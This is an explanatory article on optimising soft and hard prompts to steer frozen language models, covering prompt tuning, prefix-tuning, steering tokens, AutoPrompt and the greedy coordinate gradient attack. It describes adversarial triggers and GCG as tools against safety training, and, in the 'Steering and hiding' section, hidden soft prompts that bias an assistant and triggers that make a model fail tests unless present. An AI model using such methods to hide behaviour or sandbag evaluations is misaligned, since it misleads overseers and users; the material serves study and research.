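# Optimised token embeddings and prompts for steering or hiding language model behaviour

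## What does it mean to optimise a model's input?

Input optimisation uses a search algorithm to find an input that makes a trained language model behave in a chosen way. The model is called frozen because its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) stay fixed during the search. The algorithm can search for text, or directly for the vectors on which the model computes. Researchers have used such methods since about 2019, at first mostly to adapt one large model to many tasks without retraining it for each one, and later also to attack models' safety training.

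### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "empowers", which splits into " em" and "powers". GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as the standard teaching example because later models share its basic design, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-4-class models have roughly 100,000, according to course slides from LUMS (2026), a university in Lahore.

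GPT-2's tokeniser splits the text "One, two," into four tokens: "One", a comma, " two" (the space belongs to the token) and another comma. Each token has a numerical ID, and Hugging Face's *Next token prediction with GPT* lists these four IDs as 3198, 11, 734 and 11. The IDs are only labels, so token 735 has no particular relation to token 734.

The model then looks up each ID in its embedding table, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In the version of GPT-2 used in Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million of the model's 124.4 million parameters. So "One, two," becomes four rows of 768 numbers. The second and fourth rows both represent the comma, so they are identical until the model adds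 a vector to each row to mark its position in the sequence.

Unlike IDs, embeddings have a geometry. The Calvin University demo compares the embedding of " aunt" with every row of the table by dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The highest scorers include " niece", " grandmother" and " uncle". Subtracting "he" from "she" and adding the difference to "his" gives a vector whose best match is " her". But the table holds only 50,257 points in a space of 768 dimensions, so almost every location in that space belongs to no token. The model can still compute with vectors at those locations, and soft prompts, described below, make use of this.

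From the embeddings onward the computation is a stack of layers, twelve in this version of GPT-2. Each layer lets every position draw on information from the positions before it, a step called attention, and then transforms each position separately. At the end the model compares the vector at the last position with every token in the vocabulary, which yields 50,257 scores $u_1, u_2, \dots$, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that sum to one:

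$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

For the input "One, two," GPT-2 gives " three" a probability of 39.71%. To write more than one token, the program running the model appends the chosen token to the input and repeats the procedure.

The loss is the number that a search is meant to lower. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a desired output. For " three" the loss is 0.92, using natural logarithms. In Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*, the most likely token after "This weekend I plan to" is " go", with a probability of only 5.79% and so a loss of 2.85. The loss for an output of several tokens is the sum of the tokens' losses. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes how ordinary training lowers this same log loss by adjusting the weights. Input optimisation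 instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

### One loss, two search spaces

Unsurprisingly, an input can steer a frozen model. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, give the example of "Barack", which makes "Obama" much more likely as the next word. They thought it less obvious whether some context could make a model carry out a whole task, such as describing a table of data in a sentence. In their preliminary tests, plain instructions for such tasks failed on GPT-2 and on BART, another model of the time. Only the much larger GPT-3 could follow them. This weakness prompted the idea of computing the context instead of writing it, which researchers still use even though later models follow written instructions far better.

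Suppose that the wanted continuation of "One, two," is " four". A person might put "Powers of two:" in front and see what happens. An algorithm treats the $m$ positions in front as unknowns and solves for them. Write $E$ for the lookup in the embedding table, $x$ for the text that stays fixed, $y$ for the desired output and $\theta$ for the frozen weights. The unknown is $P$, an array of $m$ vectors with $d$ numbers each, and its loss is the average over whatever examples the searcher has:

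$$L(P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid P, E(x))\big]$$

The search over vectors is then

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \,\in\, \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}} L(P)$$

and the search over tokens, with $V$ for the vocabulary, is

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \,\in\, V^m} L\big(E(t_1), \dots, E(t_m)\big).$$

The first kind of search yields a soft prompt, a sequence of freely optimised vectors that need not match any token. The second yields a hard prompt, which is any sequence of real tokens, whether written by a person or an algorithm. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats both searches as one problem, but maximises a performance score, called fitness in the evolutionary literature, instead of minimising a loss. Maximising a score is equivalent to minimising its negative, but the choice of score still matters. Accuracy, for instance, works well as a fitness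 score but is useless as a loss for gradient descent, because a very small change to the input almost never flips an answer from wrong to right.

The two formulas differ only in the set under the "arg min". Every token sequence is also an array of vectors, so the best soft prompt can never have a higher loss than the best hard prompt of the same length, when both are measured on the loss being optimised. Li and Liang call continuous embeddings "strictly more expressive" in this sense. The claim applies only to the best soft prompt, which a search may not find. When Li and Liang optimised their prefixes directly, the results were very sensitive to the starting values and the step size.

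The vector version has a gradient to follow. Twenty vectors for the small GPT-2 are 15,360 numbers. Nudge any one of them slightly and the loss changes slightly, because each operation between the input and the loss is smooth. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training relies on, gives the slope of the loss with respect to all 15,360 numbers at once, and the search takes a small step downhill:

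$$P \leftarrow P - \eta \, \nabla_P L(P)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then it repeats.

Nothing comparable works directly on tokens, because nothing lies between token 734 and token 735. The number of possible prompts is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ different 20-token prompts, and a machine that tested a billion a second for a century would get through about $3 \times 10^{18}$ of them. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary still allows about $10^{94}$. Even changing just one of the twenty tokens offers about two million options, and testing each one requires running the model.

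When the input must consist of real tokens, one can still compute the gradient at the current tokens' embeddings, and it still indicates which direction would lower the loss. But there may be no token in that direction, or only a distant one, whose loss the gradient predicts poorly. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) tunes hard prefixes (real tokens), soft prefixes (free vectors) and hybrids with tokens at some positions and vectors at others, all on the same loss.

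### Three families of search

The simplest methods run gradient descent on the input vectors themselves. The standard one is prompt tuning, which trains a handful of vectors at the input layer. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. The trained vectors, called a soft prompt, are not text and can't be typed into a chat window, so whoever runs the model has to insert them after the embedding lookup.

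Discrete search uses real tokens throughout, or at least returns to them. It proposes a change to the current prompt, measures the loss and keeps the change if the loss falls. Many of these methods, including the well-known greedy coordinate gradient, use gradients to decide which of the two million swaps to test. The algorithm in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) instead maintains continuous vectors. It replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in the table (a step called projection), computes the gradient at those embeddings, and applies that gradient to the continuous vectors. These gradient-based methods need white-box access, but the finished prompt is ordinary text that anyone can paste into any model, including one whose weights are secret. Whether it has the same effect there is a question of transfer, which means the effect of an optimised input on models or prompts outside the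 search. Other discrete methods don't use gradients. Some have a second language model suggest rewordings, and others use a reinforcement-learning program that picks tokens and receives a reward.

Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates, score each one for fitness, discard the weak ones and produce new candidates by mutating or recombining the rest. They need only the model's outputs (black-box access), so they can be used on commercial models behind an interface, and the fitness score does not have to be differentiable. Li and colleagues consider them particularly suited to tokens, but evolution strategies, a type of evolutionary method that mutates lists of numbers, can also optimise soft prompts if the interface accepts vectors.

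These categories overlap. EvoPrompt, one of the better-known evolutionary systems, uses a language model to mutate prompts. *LatentPrompt* (Bystroński, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) searches among vectors but still produces readable text. It took five prompts for classifying the sentiment of financial news, encoded them as vectors with a separate model, blended random pairs, and had a language model write the blends out as fifteen new prompts. Accuracy on the test data rose from 75.36% for the best original prompt to 78.14% for the best new one. One round on one data set is weak evidence that the method is good, but it shows that a search can work with continuous vectors while treating the model that performs the task as a black box.

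### What separates it from fine-tuning, steering vectors and hand-written prompts

Fine-tuning lowers the same kind of loss by changing the weights, so full fine-tuning requires storing a new copy of the whole network for every task. For the larger GPT-2 that Li and Liang mention, each copy has 774 million parameters, compared with about 250,000 for one of their prefixes. Because the weights stay frozen when only the input is optimised, removing that input restores the original model exactly, and a single model can serve one user with a prefix and the next user without.

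A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations, the intermediate vectors that pass from layer to layer, to push the output towards a behaviour. Like an optimised input, it leaves the weights unchanged, but it alters the computation partway through, whereas a prompt changes only the input to the first layer. Applying a steering vector requires access to the model's internals on every run. Prefix-tuning falls between the two: its trained prefix supplies the activations at every layer for a few extra positions, and it affects the positions of the real text only through attention. Li and Liang chose this design because optimising the input embeddings alone is less expressive than intervening at all layers.

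Writing prompts by hand explores the same space as discrete search, with a person proposing the candidates. People are slow at this, but they have the large advantage of knowing what the words mean. However, they can't reliably tell which details affect the model's output. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) gave models five worked examples before asking them to sort sentences into five emotions. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which five examples they drew. Such large differences between prompts that look equally sensible are the best argument for automating the search.

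### Steering and hiding

Steering a model means using its input to produce a wanted behaviour, such as a correct label, a style of writing, a particular sentence, or an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. The loss or fitness measures how close the output comes to that behaviour.

Hiding means concealing an instruction, a capability or a behaviour from someone who inspects the model. For example, a shop's AI assistant might run with a soft prompt that makes it favour one brand, and the text log of the conversation would not contain that instruction. A model might also fail an arithmetic test unless its input contains a trigger, which is an input pattern that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. An examiner without the trigger would then underrate the model. The formulas above have no separate score for hiding because it depends on the inspector. One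 inspector may read only the prompt, another may sample thousands of outputs, and a third may examine the activations.

A prompt can be unreadable without being hidden. Bystroński and colleagues note that RLPrompt, a reinforcement-learning method, often produces strings resembling "gibberish tokens". Readers can see at once that someone inserted such a string, even though they cannot tell what it does.

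## How does gradient descent on embeddings steer a frozen model?

Training a soft prompt works like ordinary neural-network training, except that it updates only a few vectors placed next to the user's text, not the model's weights.

### One training step

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for T5, a family of Google models whose largest member, T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters. Suppose that the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, and that the soft prompt has five vectors. One training step on a 60-token review goes like this:

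1. The program looks up the review's 60 tokens in the embedding table and places the five vectors in front of them. The input is now an array of 65 rows, with 4,096 numbers in each.
2. The frozen model processes all 65 rows and gives a probability for each possible output.
3. The program computes the loss from the probability of the correct label.
4. A backward pass gives the gradient for the soft prompt. It runs through every frozen layer, since that is the only route from the loss back to the input.
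5. The program moves the five vectors a small step downhill. The weights and the review's own embeddings stay as they were.

In practice, the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each update, so that the vectors suit the task as a whole rather than a single review. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with batches of 32 examples.

Five vectors of 4,096 numbers give 20,480 trainable parameters, about 0.0002% of the model. A fine-tuned copy of T5-XXL takes up 42 GiB, while the five vectors take up about 80 kilobytes at the same precision. The saving in computation is much smaller, because the model must still run forwards and backwards on every example. Li and Liang's related method took 0.2 hours for one pass over 22,000 training examples, compared with 0.3 hours for full fine-tuning.

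### Where the descent ends

A toy model shows why the result is usually not a token. Its vocabulary has four tokens with two-number embeddings, and its loss is the squared distance from the point (2, 2):

$$L(p) = (p_1 - 2)^2 + (p_2 - 2)^2, \qquad \nabla L(p) = 2\,\big(p - (2,2)\big)$$

Start the descent at token A with a step size of 0.25. Each step then covers half of the remaining distance.

| Input | Vector | Loss |
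|---|---|---|
| Token A | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Token B | (0, 1) | 5 |
| Token C | (−1, 0) | 13 |
| Token D | (0.9, 0.9) | 2.42 |
| After 1 step from A | (1.5, 1) | 1.25 |
| After 2 steps | (1.75, 1.5) | 0.31 |
| After 3 steps | (1.875, 1.75) | 0.08 |
| Limit | (2, 2) | 0 |

After one step, the vector already has a lower loss than any token. Descent then continues to (2, 2), which is not in the table. Projection would replace this vector with D, the nearest token, and raise the loss to 2.42. The solution has a length of 2.83, while the longest embedding in the table, D, has a length of 1.27. Trained vectors in real models are also often longer than any token embedding.

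A real loss has more than one low point, so gradient descent can settle in a poor one. Where it settles depends partly on where it starts.

### From every layer to the input layer alone

Li and Liang's prefix-tuning came a few months before prompt tuning and optimises activations inside every layer as well as token embeddings. To make gradient descent stable, they trained a smaller matrix together with a feedforward network that expands it into the prefix, then kept only the finished prefix. Prefixes about 0.1% of the model's size roughly matched fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences. On news summaries, even prefixes of 2% fell slightly short (36.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary).

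Prompt tuning trains only the vectors at the input, and the model computes the activations at later layers. One argument for this is that those activations then adapt to each review, because every position in T5's encoder can draw on every other, whereas a prefix trained at the inner layers is the same for every review.

In their best-known experiment, Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using five sizes of T5. Soft prompts were clearly worse on small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and had closed at 11 billion parameters, the size of T5-XXL. Design choices such as prompt length also mattered less for larger models. Most of the models needed about 20 vectors to do well, but T5-XXL did well with one.

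T5 was pretrained to fill in gaps in text, and its outputs in that training always began with a special marker. Fine-tuning can easily remove this tendency, but a soft prompt often could not, and on many tasks the mid-sized models never produced a valid label. Lester and colleagues solved this by first training T5 further on ordinary text continuation, which changed the weights, but only once for all tasks.

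Freezing the weights seems to have helped on unfamiliar data. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, T5-XXL with a soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions about school textbooks, compared with 54.3 for the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model scored one to two points higher on two of the other five test sets.

These 2021 results come from models that had not been trained to follow instructions. More recently, Kirsanov and colleagues studied where soft prompts take effect inside a model. Worked examples in the prompt made the categories of a classification task easier to tell apart, starting in the early and middle layers. Soft prompts left the early and middle layers almost unchanged and acted mainly in the later ones, where the model prepares its output, but they still gave better accuracy than the worked examples. This suggests that a soft prompt mostly helps the model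 use distinctions it already draws, at least when sorting sentences into five categories, the task they tested.

### Choosing the target and the starting point

The training step needs a target, which can be a set of labelled answers, as for the film reviews. Someone has to supply these answers, but a set of answers can define a task that is hard to put into words.

The alternative is to copy the effect of a written instruction. The program runs the frozen model twice, once with "Answer in Spanish" in the prompt and once with a trainable vector instead, and adjusts the vector until the two runs give the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ with the instruction and $q_i$ its probability with the vector:

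$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the model starts its answer with "Los" 80% of the time and "Porque" 20% of the time when given the instruction, but uses each 50% of the time when given the vector. The divergence is 0.19, and it reaches zero when the vector reproduces the 80–20 split. Training on a labelled answer that begins with "Los" would instead push the probability of that word towards 100%. Matching the whole distribution therefore provides more information per example and needs no human labels, but it can only target behaviour that an instruction already produces.

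The search also needs a starting point. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's labels (such as "positive" and "negative"). The labels worked best on the smaller models, but the choice made no difference on T5-XXL.

In *EmbedGrad*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a written prompt, such as "please reason step by step", and used gradient descent on labelled answers to adjust its token embeddings. The adjustments were small enough that every optimised vector still matched its original token better than any other. Yet the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, rose from 14.74% to 58.96% on problems from the Math500 benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 56.18% to 65.34%.

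The larger gain could come entirely from ending repetition loops, without any better mathematics. Before optimisation, the small model often repeated its last phrase until it ran out of space. Hou and colleagues found such loops in over two-thirds of its failed solutions, which amounts to more than half of all the test problems. Something similar probably happened on film reviews, where the smallest model initially scored 20.24% on a choice between two answers. Guessing would get about half right, so most of its outputs can't have been valid answers.

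Larger models gained modestly, and the tests look small. On yes-or-no questions about causes, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 69.47% to 71.58%. The percentages reported for this task fit a test of 95 questions. If so, the model would have answered only two more questions correctly.

As models get larger, soft prompts come closer to matching full fine-tuning but add less to a written prompt that the model already follows well. This is why soft prompts seem to need large models in the results of Lester and colleagues, who compared them with fine-tuning, and small models in the results of Hou and colleagues, who compared them with written prompts.

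### Steering tokens and a learned "and"

A soft prompt trained for one task does only that task. Someone who wants a short answer in French needs either a new soft prompt for the combination or a way to join two existing ones. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, using 15 behaviours that a program can check: five languages, four ranges of length in words, three styles of capitalisation, and set numbers of sentences.

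Training had two stages. In the first, gradient descent trained a single vector for each behaviour, called a steering token, to match the effect of the written instruction, as measured by KL divergence. Each vector started as the average of the embeddings in its instruction, and the instruction appeared in ten wordings so that the vector would not copy the quirks of one. In the second stage, the steering tokens stayed fixed and gradient descent trained one more vector, a learned "and". The model received the user's prompt followed by two steering tokens with this vector between them, and training adjusted the vector so that the model's output matched its output under both written instructions. An extra penalty kept the vector at right angles to the steering tokens so that it would not become a copy of one of them.

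Four behaviours (German, title case, 70–90 words, and three sentences) had steering tokens but were not used to train the "and" token. Unseen combinations are those that include at least one of these four. An answer counted as correct only if it satisfied every constraint, and accuracy is the average over all possible orders of the tokens or instructions.

On Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, steering tokens satisfied unseen pairs 76.9% of the time, compared with 71.8% for written instructions. On unseen triples, the rates were 59.5% and 54.0%, even though the "and" token was trained only on pairs. The two methods performed about equally on seen combinations.

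This depended on the learned "and". The steering tokens scored 33.2% on unseen triples without it, and 47.1% with the ordinary embedding of the word "and" in its place. Radevski and colleagues also trained small weight updates for each behaviour on the same data, which scored 17.6% when merged. Steering vectors added to the model's activations almost never satisfied both constraints of a pair, and mostly broke the output.

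The advantage over written instructions did not hold for every model. The table gives percent accuracy on unseen pairs, then on unseen triples.

| Model | Written instructions | Steering tokens | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 / 54.0 | 76.9 / 59.5 | 76.3 / 62.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 / 61.4 | 75.2 / 68.0 | 78.3 / 69.2 |
| Llama 3B | 66.7 / 33.8 | 69.3 / 33.9 | 74.9 / 43.4 |
| Llama 8B | 67.8 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 39.5 | 76.3 / 52.9 |
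| OLMo 7B | 56.8 / 30.9 | 56.9 / 28.4 | 60.9 / 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.9 / 21.1 | 37.4 / 18.8 | 49.5 / 26.7 |

On Meta's Llama 8B and Google's Gemma, steering tokens alone did slightly worse than written instructions alone. Using both together beat written instructions alone on every model tested, by as much as 12.7 points on Llama 8B triples. This is the most robust result in the work, and it suggests that steering tokens and written instructions fail on different cases. On Llama 8B, for instance, steering tokens did well with capitalisation but badly with the 70–90-word limit, where written instructions did better.

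Steering tokens also depend more on order than written instructions do once there are three of them. On Qwen3-8B triples, the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst order was 25.5 points for steering tokens and 18.1 for instructions. For pairs, steering tokens varied less than instructions on Qwen3-8B (5.3 points against 7.8), but more on the Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. When JSON output was added as a fourth constraint on Qwen3-14B, the gap for steering tokens grew to 60 points and their accuracy fell to 53.5%, below the 64.4% for instructions. With each method in its best order, however, steering tokens reached 54.1% on Llama 8B triples, against 48.2% for instructions.

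The five-point lead on Qwen3-8B deserves some caution. When Radevski and colleagues varied the weight of the right-angle penalty on a smaller Qwen model, accuracy on unseen pairs moved between 63.9% and 69.1% in no clear pattern, so training details can change the result by as much as the lead. The comparison is also uneven because each steering token was trained on 50,000 examples, with answers written by a larger model, while the instructions had no training. A program could check all the constraints by counting or looking something up, so it is still unknown whether a learned "and" can combine a warm tone with a sceptical one.

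Radevski and colleagues distinguish steering tokens from soft prompts partly on the grounds that soft prompts usually add trainable numbers in every layer, which is true of prefix-tuning but not of prompt tuning. A steering token is in effect a soft prompt of length one, placed after the user's text. The new element is the vector that joins several steering tokens.

### New words

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, put the trained vector inside an ordinary sentence. They added a row to Gemma-3-4B-IT's embedding table for a new word, which the model could read but not write. They used the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". The new row started as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single". Gradient descent adjusted only this row, based on the answers that followed the new word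 in 2,100 training examples.

Each example paired an answer that showed the concept with one that did not. The loss fell as the first answer became more likely, both relative to the second and in absolute terms. This loss generally worked better than the plain log loss, especially for flattery and for overuse of the word "like".

Hewitt and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers each new word closed. The average over seven concepts was 92%. A word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of the gap between 42.9 sentences and 1.2. The exception was a word for long answers, which closed 36%. The method also worked for more unusual concepts. One word made the model bring islands into its answers whatever the topic. In a training example for that word, advice on getting promoted described being surrounded by water with no way to reach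 the "promotion mainland". The model could also describe some of the new words in English, although the training had included no such descriptions.

The trained embeddings tended to be unusually long, as in the toy table. Hewitt and colleagues tried a penalty that kept the embeddings' length near 1, which somewhat improved the results when the training sentences were more varied.

They also trained three new words together, which asked for answers that were short, that contained numbers, or that a stronger model (Google's Gemini) would rate as more probable than the usual answer. They compared these words with a prompt containing five worked examples. For short answers alone, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the new word 74%. For the "more probable" concept, which is hard to see in a handful of examples, the new word succeeded 67% of the time and the examples 28%. When a request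 combined all three concepts, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39 on an average that falls sharply if any one of them fails. Trained vectors seem to be most useful for concepts that people can't easily describe or demonstrate.

### Training on a reward

The target can also be a reward for a correct final answer. Developers now train many models to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. As a known side effect, the solutions become more alike and the model stops finding unusual ones.

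Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, used soft prompts to keep the solutions varied. The model stayed frozen, and reinforcement learning changed only the soft prompts. Each started from a written strategy, for example to set up equations and solve them exactly, or to split the problem into cases. For every problem the model wrote four solutions with each of two soft prompts. A small classifier then tried to guess from each solution which soft prompt had produced it. If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution, $z$ the soft prompt and $q$ the classifier's probability for $z$, the total reward is

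$$R(x,y) + \beta \log q(z \mid x, y)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is highest when the two soft prompts lead to recognisably different solutions. With $\beta$ at 0.01 it is tiny next to the reward for correctness, so it matters mainly when the four solutions are all right or all wrong.

The best result came from Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems. The base model solved 52.0% of them in at least one of four attempts. Soft prompts trained on correctness alone raised this to 57.6%, and adding the diversity term raised it to 69.2%, the same as reinforcement learning on all the weights. Training the soft prompts took between a sixth and a third as much computing time as reinforcement learning.

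Other results are mixed. On Qwen3-8B, the diversity term added less than one point on the same test (66.4% to 67.2%), while training all the weights reached 74.2%. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the written strategies alone raised Qwen3-4B from 54.13% to 67.39%, and the full method added only another 3.7 points. On the smallest model, the method made no real difference to the AMC score. The paper's results table gives the base model 68.22%, although its text describes a jump from a base score of 46.04%, even for soft prompts without the diversity term.

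Xu and colleagues suggest that such soft prompts could supply varied solutions for training a model's own weights, but they leave that to future work.

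## How can gradients guide a search over whole tokens?

The gradient at the current tokens' embeddings can guide a search over whole tokens in two ways. Some methods use it to pick promising token swaps, then test them. Others optimise a continuous variable while pushing it towards real tokens.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose that a prompt has token $a$ at some position. Let $e_a$ be its embedding and $g$ the gradient of the loss at that position. If the loss were a perfectly straight slope, moving from $e_a$ to another token's embedding $e_v$ would change it by the dot product of the move and the gradient:

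$$L(e_v) - L(e_a) \approx (e_v - e_a)\cdot g$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which leaves out the curvature of the loss.

The toy table from the previous section has four tokens, and its loss is the squared distance from (2, 2). At token A (1, 0), the gradient is (−2, −4). Moving from A to D changes the embedding by (−0.1, 0.9), so the predicted change in loss is 0.2 − 3.6 = −3.4.

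| Swap A for | Move | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token B | (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| Token C | (−2, 0) | +4 | +8 |
| Token D | (−0.1, 0.9) | −3.4 | −2.58 |

The estimate ranks the three swaps correctly, but it wrongly predicts that B will reduce the loss. For this loss, the error equals the squared length of the move: 2 for B, 4 for C and 0.82 for D. Distant tokens therefore get the worst estimates. For a fifth token, F, at (3, 4), the predicted change is −20, although the loss at A is only 5 and cannot fall below zero. The true change is 0. A program that relied only on the estimate would choose F over D. To avoid such mistakes, the program has to run the model on its best candidates and compute their exact losses.

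Many descriptions use a different but equivalent form of the estimate. They represent token $a$ by a one-hot vector $x$, which has a 1 in the place of token $a$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $x$ by the embedding table $E$ picks out row $a$, so $e_a = E^\top x$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $x$ has one entry for every token:

$$\nabla_x L = E\,g, \qquad (\nabla_x L)_v = e_v \cdot g$$

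At token A in the toy table, the entries are −2 for A itself, −4 for B, +2 for C and −5.4 for D. Subtracting A's entry from the others gives −2, +4 and −3.4, as before. This step subtracts the same number from every candidate, so a program that only ranks them can skip it. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) note in *ADAPT* that the one-hot form is practical because a matrix multiplication has a derivative, unlike a row lookup, so ordinary software can compute all the scores in a backward pass.

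In the one-hot form, moving 1% of the weight from A to D gives the blend (0.999, 0.009). Its loss is 0.0339 lower than A's, almost exactly 1% of the predicted drop of 3.4. The estimate for the full swap is accurate only if moving the remaining 99% lowers the loss at the same rate.

For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient at all 20 positions. Two million dot products then score every possible single-token swap, which takes much less compute than running the model two million times.

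### From single letters to shared prompts

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to fool a classifier that read news articles letter by letter. It chose the letter change predicted to increase the loss most. In one example, changing the "d" in "mood" to a "P" made the classifier relabel a report about a South African township from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. To combine several changes, *HotFlip* used beam search, which keeps the few best partial solutions at every stage. It ranked these by the sum of their estimates instead of computing the exact loss of every option, and it recomputed the gradient after each change.

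Changing letters this way caused the classifier to make a mistake with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. Whole words were harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one, they could make another classifier mislabel only 2% of the film reviews it had labelled correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence that would change a model's output when placed in front of any text. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts to estimate each token's effect on the whole batch. They started from a repeated filler word such as "the" and worked through the positions from left to right. At each position they computed the exact loss for the tokens with the best estimates, usually 20 to 100 of them. Testing several candidates instead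 of accepting the top one greatly improved the results. Three words lowered a small classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

Because tokens can be pieces of words, a sequence found by the search may change when it is converted to text and back. If the search places " to" next to "day", the tokeniser will encode the finished text as the single token " today", and the model will receive a different input from the one the search optimised. Wallace and colleagues converted the sequence to text and back after each replacement. They rarely saw a problem, but their sequences had only about three to six tokens.

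Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, applied the same idea to useful tasks with BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in blanks in a text. To classify a film review, they gave the model the review, a few free tokens and a blank, and counted words such as "marvelous" in the blank as a positive label. In each round, they used one batch of examples to shortlist tokens for a position and a separate batch to compute the exact loss for each. They used a third set to choose the final prompt. Separate batches reduce the chance of choosing a token because it happens to suit a few reviews.

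RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with the optimised prompt, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten one. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. The handwritten prompt was a single attempt made before the search, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap. Trying out the search's settings on this task took two days on eight graphics cards. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) later used the same loop with a stricter rule, rejecting any candidate that did not lower the current loss.

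### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made a small change to AutoPrompt and called the result greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). They developed it to test safety training, but it works with any target text. Suppose that the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the aim is to make the model begin its answer with "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". With the settings they used, the algorithm works like this:

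1. Place 20 arbitrary tokens after the question.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 positions.
3. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative scores. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Draw 512 candidates. For each one, pick a random position and a random token from that position's list, and leave the other 19 tokens alone.
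5. Run the model forwards on all 512 candidates and compute the exact loss of each.
6. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new prompt, and go back to step 2.

After 500 rounds, the program has run 256,000 candidates through the model and computed only 500 gradients. Step 5 takes nearly all the computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000, running every possible swap through the model would take about 4,000 times as many forward passes.

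A target opening longer than the single token "Die" ties the answer to both the language and the subject. With "Die" alone, the search could find a prompt that makes the model answer in English or talk about something else. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) also used answering in German as a harmless test of GCG, but with a loss that compares activations instead of output words.

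A prompt found this way may work only on the question about France. To make it work on others, the program adds up the losses and gradients over several questions, each with its own German opening, and limits the length of each gradient so that no single question dominates. Zou and colleagues got better results by adding a question only once the current prompt worked on the earlier ones. The program can also add up losses and gradients over several models, provided they share a tokeniser. Entry 734 of the one-hot gradient then refers to the same token in every model, whereas embeddings from different models may not have the same number of dimensions.

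AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests candidates only there. GCG spreads its candidates over all positions for the same number of forward passes, so a round can still find an improvement when one position has no good replacement. With this change, GCG produced the exact target text in 88% of cases on one early chat model, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. The settings may explain part of the gap, because with 256 tokens on each list, a search confined to one position has at most 256 different candidates for its 512 tests.

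As written, step 6 adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if its loss is higher than the current prompt's. The loss can therefore rise between rounds, which wastes some rounds but can also help the search escape a local minimum.

### Noisy estimates and dead ends

Cardoso and colleagues tested how good the estimate is in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They wanted prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature rather than produce a chosen output. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to particular content, such as text about magnets. The researchers replayed earlier GCG runs for 50 features and tried new swaps along the way.

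Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates helped more often. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the estimate seems useful for discarding most of the vocabulary but not for ranking the rest. This is a good reason for GCG to draw randomly from its lists instead of testing only the highest-ranked tokens.

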